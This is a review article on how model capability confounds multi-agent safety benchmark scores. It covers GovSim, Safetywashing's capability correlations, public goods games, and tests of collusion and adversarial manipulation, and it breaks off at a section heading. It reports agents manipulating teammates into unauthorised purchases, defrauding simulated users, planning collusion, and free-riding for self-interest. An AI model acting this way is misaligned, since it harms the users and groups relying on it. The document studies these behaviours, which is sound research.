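# Capability confounds in multi-agent safety scores

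## What multi-agent safety scores measure and how capability enters them

A multi-agent safety benchmark is a standard set of test situations in which several AI agents act in one environment, and a rule that turns the outcome into a number. The agents are usually language models with memory and software tools, so they can send messages, make bookings or edit files over many steps. Researchers build these tests because some hazards arise only when agents interact. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues list collusion, errors that cascade from one agent to the next, leaks of sensitive information and failures to coordinate. They argue that tests of a single model cannot predict these hazards.

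A multi-agent safety score depends on the models' capabilities as well as their dispositions, so a group that preserves its shared resource isn't necessarily made up of cooperative models. A model that cannot plan a few months ahead will ruin a shared fishery whatever its inclinations, and a model that cannot keep a lie consistent over forty messages will be bad at fraud even if it is willing to commit it.

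### Capability, competence and propensity

General capability is what a model can do across many tasks. Researchers usually summarize it as one number, often an average over several benchmarks. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) instead uses a model's Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Task competence is the narrower ability to make the particular moves that a test environment requires. A model may be excellent at mathematics and still fail to submit its finished work.

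Propensity is what a model tends to do when it is able to do either of two things, such as share or withhold. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes a similar distinction between ability and propensity, noting that an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. An agent that never held a secret could not have leaked one, so the absence of leaks is not evidence about its propensity to leak.

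In statistics, a confound is a variable that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for that of something else. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. A capability confound is a difference in capability that affects a safety score and that readers mistake for a difference in the safety property the score is named after. Capability's influence on the score is not an error in itself.

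Experimenters can sometimes remove the capability confound by holding the model fixed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs every agent in a team on the same model and varies the relations between the agents, so differences in capability within the team cannot create leaders or followers. This method cannot be used to compare two models, because swapping the model changes both its capability and its propensities.

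How much a failure reveals about the parties' motives also depends on the structure of the test situation. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. When five people share a kitchen, for example, each saves ten minutes by leaving the washing-up to the others, but each would give up those ten minutes for a clean kitchen. In a coordination game, the parties gain by choosing actions that fit together, and the difficulty is working out which to choose. If two friends are cut off during a phone call, they get the engaged tone if both redial and no call if both wait. Neither friend gains from the failure, so it is little evidence of how much either wanted to talk. A dirty kitchen is harder to interpret because either selfishness or disorganisation could produce it.

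### The kinds of score

The most direct score is a group's joint output on a shared task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut ran ten copies of one model for twenty rounds. They scattered 100 pieces of information among the agents and gave each agent two open tasks at a time. Each task required four pieces, and agents could request and send pieces without penalty. A scripted policy that always asks, always sends and submits immediately completed about 204 tasks, and a model's score is its total as a percentage of that ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% and GPT-4.1-mini 6%.

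Greater capability should raise such a number, because agents have to track what they lack, ask whoever holds it, and notice when a task is ready. GPT-4.1-mini submitted only 11% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, and reluctance to help others can't have contributed to that failure.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, make the same complaint about joint tasks set in elaborate simulators: a team that does badly may have failed to coordinate, or the scene may have overwhelmed it. In their own environment, DivvyBench, agents only choose a target at each step, and they cannot talk. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if all the agents pick them in the same step. Success still depends on skill in this simpler setting. With the same model and the same inputs, replacing one prescribed sequence of reasoning steps in the prompt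 with another raised the success rate from 71.1% to 99.6%, which is more plausibly a change in the agents' skill than in their goodwill.

Other benchmarks track whether a shared resource survives. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Ten tons each is sustainable. If each agent takes twelve, 80 tons are left at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Survival time is the number of months, at most twelve, for which the stock stays above five tons. Survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. Piatti and colleagues also record the total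 catch, how efficiently and how equally the agents used the lake, and how often an agent took more than the sustainable amount.

Foresight helps here. Among the 2024 models, Llama-3-8B never sustained the resource past the first month, while GPT-4o sustained it for 9.3 months on average, and the resource survived in 53% of its runs. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. Capability could also lower the score, because a more capable agent may be better at recognising that it can profit from its neighbours' restraint. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which players could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who did not. Models built for extended reasoning were more likely than the others to take the benefits without contributing.

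A simpler measure is the share of cooperative moves in short games. For GT-HarmBench, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 high-stakes scenarios around six two-player games and had fifteen models each play against a copy of itself. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the pair reaches the outcome with the highest total welfare. It averaged 61% overall and 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two players who each chose by coin toss would both cooperate in that game 25% of the time.

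The effect of capability on this score depends on the game. In games where the players only need to match, working out what the other will pick should help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that understands the payoffs better can see that defecting benefits it. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested equilibrium about 91% of the time. This changed the presentation rather than the models' capability, but it suggests what a model may do once it sees the game's underlying structure. Weak models also lose points because an answer that the scoring program cannot read as a move counts as a failure.

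The Cooperative AI Foundation worries about the opposite mistake, that of mistaking "strategic incompetence" for cooperation when agents are not yet good enough at pursuing their own goals. It adds that cooperativeness is hard to tell apart from general reasoning in more complex scenarios.

For attack success, by contrast, a lower number is better. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) presents BAD-ACTS, a benchmark that places one corrupted agent in a team, such as one that plans travel. The corrupted agent tries to manipulate the other agents into a specified harmful action, such as a purchase the user never authorised. The score is the share of attempts in which the action takes place, and it ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the model.

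A more capable agent may recognise the manipulation and refuse, but it may also be better at carrying out whatever it has agreed to do. Nöther and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to engage in the harmful behaviour. In a test of single agents, *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that some smaller models "failed safely" because they could not follow the attack's steps.

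Testing ordinary work alongside the attacks is a partial safeguard. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines 300 attacks with 100 harmless tasks and reports a single score that joins safety with task effectiveness. A team that resists every attack because it gets nothing done should at least do badly on the harmless tasks.

In the remaining kind of benchmark, the score measures the harm a group does. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social platform with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all language-model agents, and instructed the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. The safety score is one minus the share of users who lost money. A more capable model looks less safe on this measure. Fraudsters running on Llama-3.1-8B deceived 2% of users, while those on DeepSeek-R1 deceived 41%.

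The direction reverses when the more capable model plays the users being targeted. Against fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3, 11% of users running on Qwen-2.5-32B lost money, compared with 1% of users running on DeepSeek-V3. Predicting whether a better model will raise or lower this score therefore requires knowing which role it plays.

*Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion as regret, the gap between the best joint result the whole group could have reached and the one it did reach. Less capable agents also fall short of the best result, so regret alone does not distinguish collusion from incompetence. The same study found that some agents planned collusion in their messages but then often chose non-collusive actions. Such agents score well on a measure based on actions, but the score alone does not show whether they decided against the plan or failed to carry it out.

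Two benchmarks labeled "safety" can therefore respond to capability in opposite ways. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Their index of agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the four benchmarks covered multi-agent risks, and differences in capability are only one possible cause of the disagreement. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute one safety score for another.

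### Comparing models

To see how closely a safety score follows capability, researchers often compute Spearman's rank correlation over a model panel, the set of models being compared. They rank the models by capability and again by safety score, then measure how well the two rankings agree. The coefficient is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are almost unrelated.

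The rank correlation coefficient depends only on how each score orders the models, so the two scores can use different units. Yadav and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.08 for the eight models in their joint-output test. When one score measures general capability and the other measures safety, the coefficient is called the capabilities correlation. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues computed it for many benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024).

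An example with invented numbers shows how a ranking can mislead. Suppose that an agent cooperates only when it is willing to help and also manages to do so, and that the two are independent. Then

cooperation score = willingness × competence.

Model A has a willingness of 0.9 and a competence of 0.5, so it scores 0.45. Model B has a willingness of 0.6 and a competence of 0.95, so it scores 0.57. B ranks higher even though it declines to help four times in ten. Its competence is 1.9 times A's, so its score is about 27% higher despite its willingness being a third lower. With B's competence, A would score 0.855, and it would need a competence of only about 0.63 to match B's score.

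Capability also affects safety scores based on harm, but it lowers them instead of raising them. Suppose a third invented model is willing to defraud 0.9 of the time but able to do so only 0.1 of the time. It does harm at a rate of 0.09, so its safety score is 0.91. A fourth, willing 0.3 of the time and able 0.8 of the time, does harm at a rate of 0.24 and scores only 0.76, even though it is less willing to defraud.

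Real tests are more complicated than multiplying two factors, and most measure only the product. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that expects to fail may not try, and one that understands the game better may pursue a different goal. Whatever the reason for the difference, anyone who relies on the help will get more from B than from A.

What a developer may claim when a new model scores better than its predecessor depends on how safety relates to capability. If safety scores mostly track general capability, the developer may claim as safety progress only the part of the gain that exceeds what capability would predict. If cooperation does not reliably rise with capability, a better cooperation score is evidence of an improvement that greater capability alone would not have brought. If competence is part of safety, the developer may claim the whole gain.

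## The view that safety scores mostly track general capability

The criticism that many safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability dates from 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of safety scores with the models' general capability and concluded that around half were closely tied to it. A developer could raise such a score by training a larger model. Presenting that increase as progress on safety would be safetywashing, even if no one meant to mislead.

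On this view, safety researchers should aim for differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety properties beyond what growth in capability brings by itself. Ren and colleagues compare AI with ordinary computing, where engineers can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked there as capability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could present a faster chip as security research.

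They also distrust armchair arguments about which properties come with capability, because opposite conclusions can both sound reasonable. For example, someone might argue that resistance to malicious inputs has nothing to do with intelligence, since being resistant to poison doesn't make a person smarter, while someone else could argue that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. Ren and colleagues set out similar pairs of arguments for most of the research areas they examined before turning to the data.

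The newest models they tested were from spring 2024, and none of their benchmarks puts several agents in one environment. The view therefore needs separate evidence for groups of agents, and the best such evidence comes from GovSim, the shared-resource simulation.

### From benchmark results to a correlation

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and Winogrande (common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to). They standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

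They then reduced the twelve columns to one by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weights for which the weighted sum of a model's results varies most from model to model. If B_ij is the standardised result of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark, then the capability score of model i is

c_i = B_i1 w_1 + B_i2 w_2 + … + B_i12 w_12,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. For the chat models, this one number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the table, because a model that does well on one of the benchmarks usually does well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B came top with 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the smallest Qwen model came last with −7.56. Zero is the panel's average, so the scores only compare these models with one another.

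Before computing capabilities correlations from these scores, Ren and colleagues converted every safety score so that higher meant safer. For example, they used the share of attacks that failed. They write correlations as percentages, so 82.2% is a coefficient of 0.822.

The result could depend on which twelve benchmarks went into the table, so the researchers also correlated each safety score with the amount of computation used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models. They estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training a model with more computation is not safety research, so a strong correlation with compute makes it harder to present the score as a measure of safety work.

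To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests already accepted as measuring similar things. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They argue that a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level is not very distinct from a capability benchmark. They call anything below 40% low.

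### Which scores follow capability

The table gives some of Ren and colleagues' results for chat models. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
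| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by what people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
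| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, but their scores correlate with general capability in opposite directions. To do well on ETHICS, a model has to recognise what people ordinarily consider right or wrong. It can learn this from text, as it learns chemistry or French, whether or not it would act on it. MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy scores depend on what the model does, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of propensity do, but they warn against relying even on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

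QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Although this is safety research, QuALITY tests reading comprehension, so a better reader scores higher.

Ren and colleagues' clearest example of safetywashing involves BBQ, a test of social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the text gives no basis for choosing one person over another, so a model that chooses anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions have a −37.3% correlation with capability. In the disambiguated questions, which the designers included for comparison, the text supplies the answer, and the correlation is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

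### Taking capability out of a metric

Ren and colleagues think a safety metric can be separate from capability. Their best example of a mostly separate metric comes from calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. An alternative is the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. For each level of confidence, it compares the confidence with the share of answers that were right, then takes the square root of the average squared difference. Lower scores are better on both measures.

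Let c be the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and a(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. With E for the average over all answers, the Brier score for the chosen answers splits into two terms:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The square root of the first term is the RMS calibration error. The second term, refinement, doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence was appropriate. It shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

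Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. The stronger model has a much better (lower) Brier score even though it is worse calibrated. RMS calibration error reverses the order, with 0 for the weak model and 0.15 for the strong one.

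Real models show the same pattern. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. They still consider the Brier score useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but it is misleading for ranking different models.

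Dropping the refinement term doesn't completely remove the correlation with accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, above the 40% threshold.

A cooperation score would be harder to split into its components than a Brier score. The Brier score can be split algebraically because the data contain both the model's confidence and whether it was right. An experimenter who sees only the product of willingness and competence must measure competence separately to divide it out.

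### The recommendations

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety evaluation report its capabilities correlation. They want benchmark designers to look for safety properties that do not rise with capability, so that competing for high scores rewards differential progress. They ask developers not to claim improved safety without such progress or use highly correlated benchmarks as safety evidence. They also advise developers to recheck the correlations regularly, since a new training technique can change how a score relates to capability. Where possible, they want the metric itself to control for capability, because in their experience researchers easily ignore norms about how to use a benchmark.

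A paper may count as safety research without anyone acting in bad faith, because a safety team wrote it or because its authors described it that way in a grant application. As a result, researchers spend effort on problems that larger models would have solved anyway. Ren and colleagues would rather see that effort go to problems that persist or get worse as models grow.

### What the correlations establish

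This view combines two claims. The first is that a safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability measures capability and little else. Ren and colleagues say that some safety areas may be examples of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. The second is that whatever the benchmark measures will tend to improve as models become more capable, so an improvement is weak evidence of separate safety work. A high correlation supports the second claim much better than the first.

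Newer cars are faster than older ones and protect their passengers better in a crash. Across cars built from 1960 to 2020, top speed would probably correlate well with crash-test results, but that wouldn't mean that crash tests measure speed.

The capability and safety scores of chat models could have a similar common cause. A company that can afford to train a large model can usually afford more safety training too. The check against compute doesn't rule this out, because such a company would spend more on both compute and safety training.

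The results for base models are better evidence because differences in safety training are unlikely to explain them. Base models have had the initial training on text but not the later training that turns them into chatbots and teaches them to refuse requests. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models and found capabilities correlations of 70.3% for ETHICS, 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

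AdvGLUE allows an even more direct comparison. This benchmark takes questions from the language test GLUE and adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the corresponding parts of GLUE without the additions. The additions were supposed to make the benchmark a test of robustness, but they did not lower its correlation with capability.

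The 67.5% yardstick favors the critique more than it appears to, because it averages correlations between pairs of single benchmarks, whereas a safety score's capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve. A composite is less noisy than any one test, so correlations with it tend to be higher. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the composite at 83% on average, although each is also part of it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability benchmarks by that standard. Chatbot Arena looks less like one at 62.1%, but so does the mathematics benchmark MATH, an undisputed measure of capability, at 61.5%.

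Ren and colleagues' treatment of negative correlations is harder to defend. They describe MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% as a low correlation, which fits their 40% threshold only if every negative correlation counts as low. They also conclude that the WMDP benchmarks of weapons knowledge, with correlations between −81% and −88%, are generally not prone to safetywashing. This is right if the only worry is that a developer will pass off a larger model as a safer one, since larger models do worse on these tests. But capability predicts the WMDP scores about as well as it predicts the QuALITY score, so a correlation of −88% calls for as much caution in interpreting a score as one of +88%. A very small model, for example, does well on WMDP because it contains hardly any biology knowledge, and its developer could advertise this as safety.

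Negative correlations can also show where safety training has had an effect. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlates with capability at −31.4% in chat models and −79.2% in base models. Base models have had no refusal training, so whether an attack succeeds probably depends mostly on whether the model can produce the harmful answer. Refusal training would reduce that dependence, which is consistent with the much weaker correlation in chat models. Ren and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the two groups of models differ in other ways, but this is the kind of evidence that their idea of differential progress requires.

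### GovSim and the shared resource

GovSim, which is not one of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, is the most detailed test of whether capability also explains how groups of agents behave. Piatti and colleagues ran it in three scenarios: the shared lake, a pasture where shepherds decide how many flocks to graze, and a river where factory owners decide how much to produce and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water. The grass and the clean water renew themselves as the fish do, so the three scenarios are mathematically equivalent.

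The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own income over many months. An agent that wanted only this month's money would have every reason to empty the lake, but even a selfish agent with a long horizon should want the lake to last. Although such an agent still has an incentive to take a little more than the others, collapse in the first month looks more like poor foresight than greed.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, with five copies of the model sharing the resource. The table gives the average number of months, out of twelve, that the resource survived.

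| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
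| Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three Llama-2 models also failed in the first month every time. Only five models lasted more than two months on average, and they were among the largest and most capable in the study. One would expect this pattern if capability determined the score.

The differences between scenarios fit this view less well. Claude-3 Opus sustained the pasture for 10.2 months but depleted the river in the first month. GPT-4-turbo always sustained the lake for the full year but sustained the pasture for only two months. A model's general capability is the same in every scenario, and presumably so is any general inclination to share. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to think about only one quantity, fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. If so, the obstacle is task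 competence.

Nine open-weight models appear both in GovSim and in the panel that Ren and colleagues ranked by capability in *Safetywashing*. The rank correlation between their capability scores and their average survival times is about 0.34, which is low by the standard of *Safetywashing*. Neither study reports this figure. Llama-3-70B has the highest capability score of the nine but never got past the first month, while Qwen-72B, which ranks sixth, survived longer.

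This coefficient is weak evidence because six of the nine models tie at one month, and because Piatti and colleagues ran compressed copies of the four largest, which may have performed worse than the originals. Adding GPT-4o raises the coefficient to about 0.54 if the order of the others stays the same. GPT-4o did best in GovSim, and in an appendix Ren and colleagues place it well above the open models. In GovSim, weak models fail, but general capability is a poor predictor of which somewhat stronger models will succeed.

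### The skills behind survival

To find out which abilities mattered, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four kinds of short problem, with 150 problems of each kind.

In the simplest kind of question, the model has to predict next month's stock. If there are 60 tons of fish and each of the five fishermen takes 4, then 40 are left, and the stock doubles to 80. In another kind, the model is told to assume that everyone takes the same amount, and has to find the largest catch per person that leaves the stock no smaller next month. With 60 tons in the lake, the answer is 6. A harder version omits the assumption, so the model has to judge for itself what the others will do. In the remaining kind, the model says how much it would catch, and any amount up to the sustainable limit counts as correct.

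For each kind of problem, Piatti and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating accuracy to average survival time. R², the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for, was 0.69 for predicting the stock, 0.76 for finding the limit with the assumption, 0.82 for finding it without the assumption, and 0.92 for choosing how much to catch.

The 0.92 is the least informative of these figures. That problem's wording is nearly the same as the game's wording when agents choose a catch, so models that choose a modest catch on their own would be expected to choose one in the game too. An agent could fail this test because it didn't know the limit or because it knew the limit and preferred to exceed it. The answers to the other three tests don't depend on the model's preferences, so those tests are better evidence about competence. Even their fit depends heavily on the five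 models that survived for more than two months, because nearly all the others are clustered at the bottom.

Some models could calculate the sustainable limit but still exhausted the resource. Llama-3-70B found the limit at least 97% of the time in every scenario when it could assume that all agents took equal amounts. When asked how much it would take itself, it stayed within the limit at most 4% of the time, and all three of its resources collapsed in the first month. Claude-3 Opus calculated the limit for the river almost perfectly, with or without that assumption, but its river also collapsed in the first month.

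One explanation is that these models recognized the limit but disregarded it. Another is that they could answer the question when prompted but didn't consider it on their own.

Piatti and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to choose between the explanations. They added a one-sentence hint to each agent's memory, telling it that if everyone took more than a given amount, the resource would shrink next month. The idea came from universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which a person asks what would happen if everybody did the same. Average survival rose by about four months, excluding two cases that were already at the maximum.

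With the hint, Llama-3-70B sustained both the lake and the river for all twelve months in every run. Claude-3 Haiku did the same with the lake, although it had found the limit there only 9% of the time even when it could assume equal catches. Both models fished sustainably once they were given the limit, which counts against the idea that they didn't care about doing so.

However, the hint both supplies a number and draws attention to what happens if everybody is greedy, which might work as a moral appeal. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to improve cooperation in GovSim with different kinds of prompt and found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts, which suggests that the number explains the hint's effect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites further support from Willis and colleagues (2025), in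 which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a common resource better than short-sighted ones.

Competence doesn't explain everything. Even with the hint, Llama-3-70B lost the pasture in the first month, though it could calculate the limit and now had it in memory. GovSim's scores don't show whether it failed to connect the number of flocks with the amount of grass or chose to exceed the limit.

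Conversation also affects the results. When GPT-4o agents couldn't talk to one another, the river lasted 2.4 months instead of 9.2. With Claude-3 Opus agents, it lasted longer without conversation, 3.8 months instead of 1.0. Across the four models compared, Piatti and colleagues found that agents exceeded the sustainable limit 22 percentage points more often without conversation, but the difference in survival time was small and not statistically significant. In at least some scenarios, groups of strong models last partly because their members can negotiate a limit they wouldn't have chosen alone.

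### Later runs

Replications support the main finding about weak models. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original claims about model size and added newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Models with this kind of training outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Spelling out the limits helped older models a good deal, and newer models coped better than older ones when the limits were only implied. One would expect both results if the original failures were mostly failures of foresight. The results are harder to reconcile with the finding that reasoning models contribute less to a common fund in a different game.

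*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, 2025) confirmed that large models can sustain the shared resource with or without the universalization hint and that smaller ones fail without it. When strong and weak models shared a resource, the strong ones could lead the weak ones to behave more like them. A weak model's score therefore depends partly on which models it is grouped with, and failing among copies of itself doesn't show that it would refuse to cooperate with agents that can sustain the resource.

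The models these two replications added date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind current systems. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had already reached the twelve-month maximum in the lake scenario in 2024. If newer models reach it in every scenario, survival time will no longer distinguish them, and its correlation with capability will disappear even if the relationship between capability and cooperation hasn't changed.

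Researchers have since used GovSim to study other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* runs it with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, but varies the relations between agents rather than their capability. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents propose and vote on rules for the fishery, which the simulation then enforces. This self-government raised the whole community's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five agents. A survival score can thus rise substantially because the agents have better rules, even if the model running them has not improved.

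## The view that cooperation does not follow from capability

In experiments with games other than GovSim, stronger models often cooperated no more than weaker ones, and in some games the models trained to reason cooperated less. Where that holds, capability alone cannot explain a rising cooperation score. In GovSim, weak models emptied the lake of fish, so longer survival times could simply mean that the new model is better at planning.

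People who hold this view accept that cooperation takes skill, but they argue that an agent skilled enough to cooperate can usually also see when it would gain by not cooperating, and that its general capability doesn't determine whether it cooperates. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between capability and joint output, even though their agents lost nothing by helping. When agents do lose something by helping, there is more reason to expect that capability won't predict cooperation.

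### Contributions to a common fund

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put seven agents through fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally among the members of the group, including those who paid nothing. An agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N therefore ends this stage with

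(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N.

If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner. The owner loses 0.77, and the group as a whole gains 0.6.

Before contributing, each agent chooses one of two institutions. After contributing, members of the sanctioning institution can spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or fine each other. One token buys either a reward of one token or a fine of three. The other institution has no rewards or fines. Counting the second allowance, each agent earns 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

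The agents cannot talk to each other. They see what the others did in earlier rounds, but under labels that change every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The prompt gives the agents the rules but not a goal.

The table shows results for four traditional models and three reasoning models, one of them at three settings of reasoning effort. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

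| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choice of the sanctioning institution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
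| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Every traditional model contributed more than every reasoning model. People who played the original version of the game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. However, they relied mainly on fines, while the language models relied mainly on rewards.

Poor task competence probably doesn't explain the low contributions. The agent only has to name a number, and o1-mini, whose groups gradually stopped contributing, correctly explained its choice. In a group without sanctions, it wrote, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That stated reason may not have produced the choice, but it shows that the model could follow the logic of free-riding.

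*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games and found the same tendency. Over repeated rounds, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less, so the extra reasoning did not help even in selfish terms.

### Reasoning training and general capability

These results concern only one kind of training, and reasoning models differ from traditional models in more than capability. Two of the three reasoning models in the public goods study are small "mini" versions. All three come from OpenAI, so the contrast may partly reflect how one company trained its models in 2024. Among the traditional models, GPT-4o contributed slightly less than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

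The o3-mini results count against the idea that thinking longer makes a model selfish. As the model's reasoning effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the high setting, and the average contribution makes the outcome of that run look better than it was. Agents contributing 12.6 tokens each should earn about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody imposes fines. These agents actually earned 37, less than if they had contributed nothing, because they spent so much on fining one another.

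In GovSim, reasoning models outlasted general-purpose models of similar size. The public goods study supports a narrower conclusion than its title: training that makes a model better at mathematics and programming doesn't reliably make it more cooperative, and in some games seems to make it less cooperative.

### Dilemmas played once

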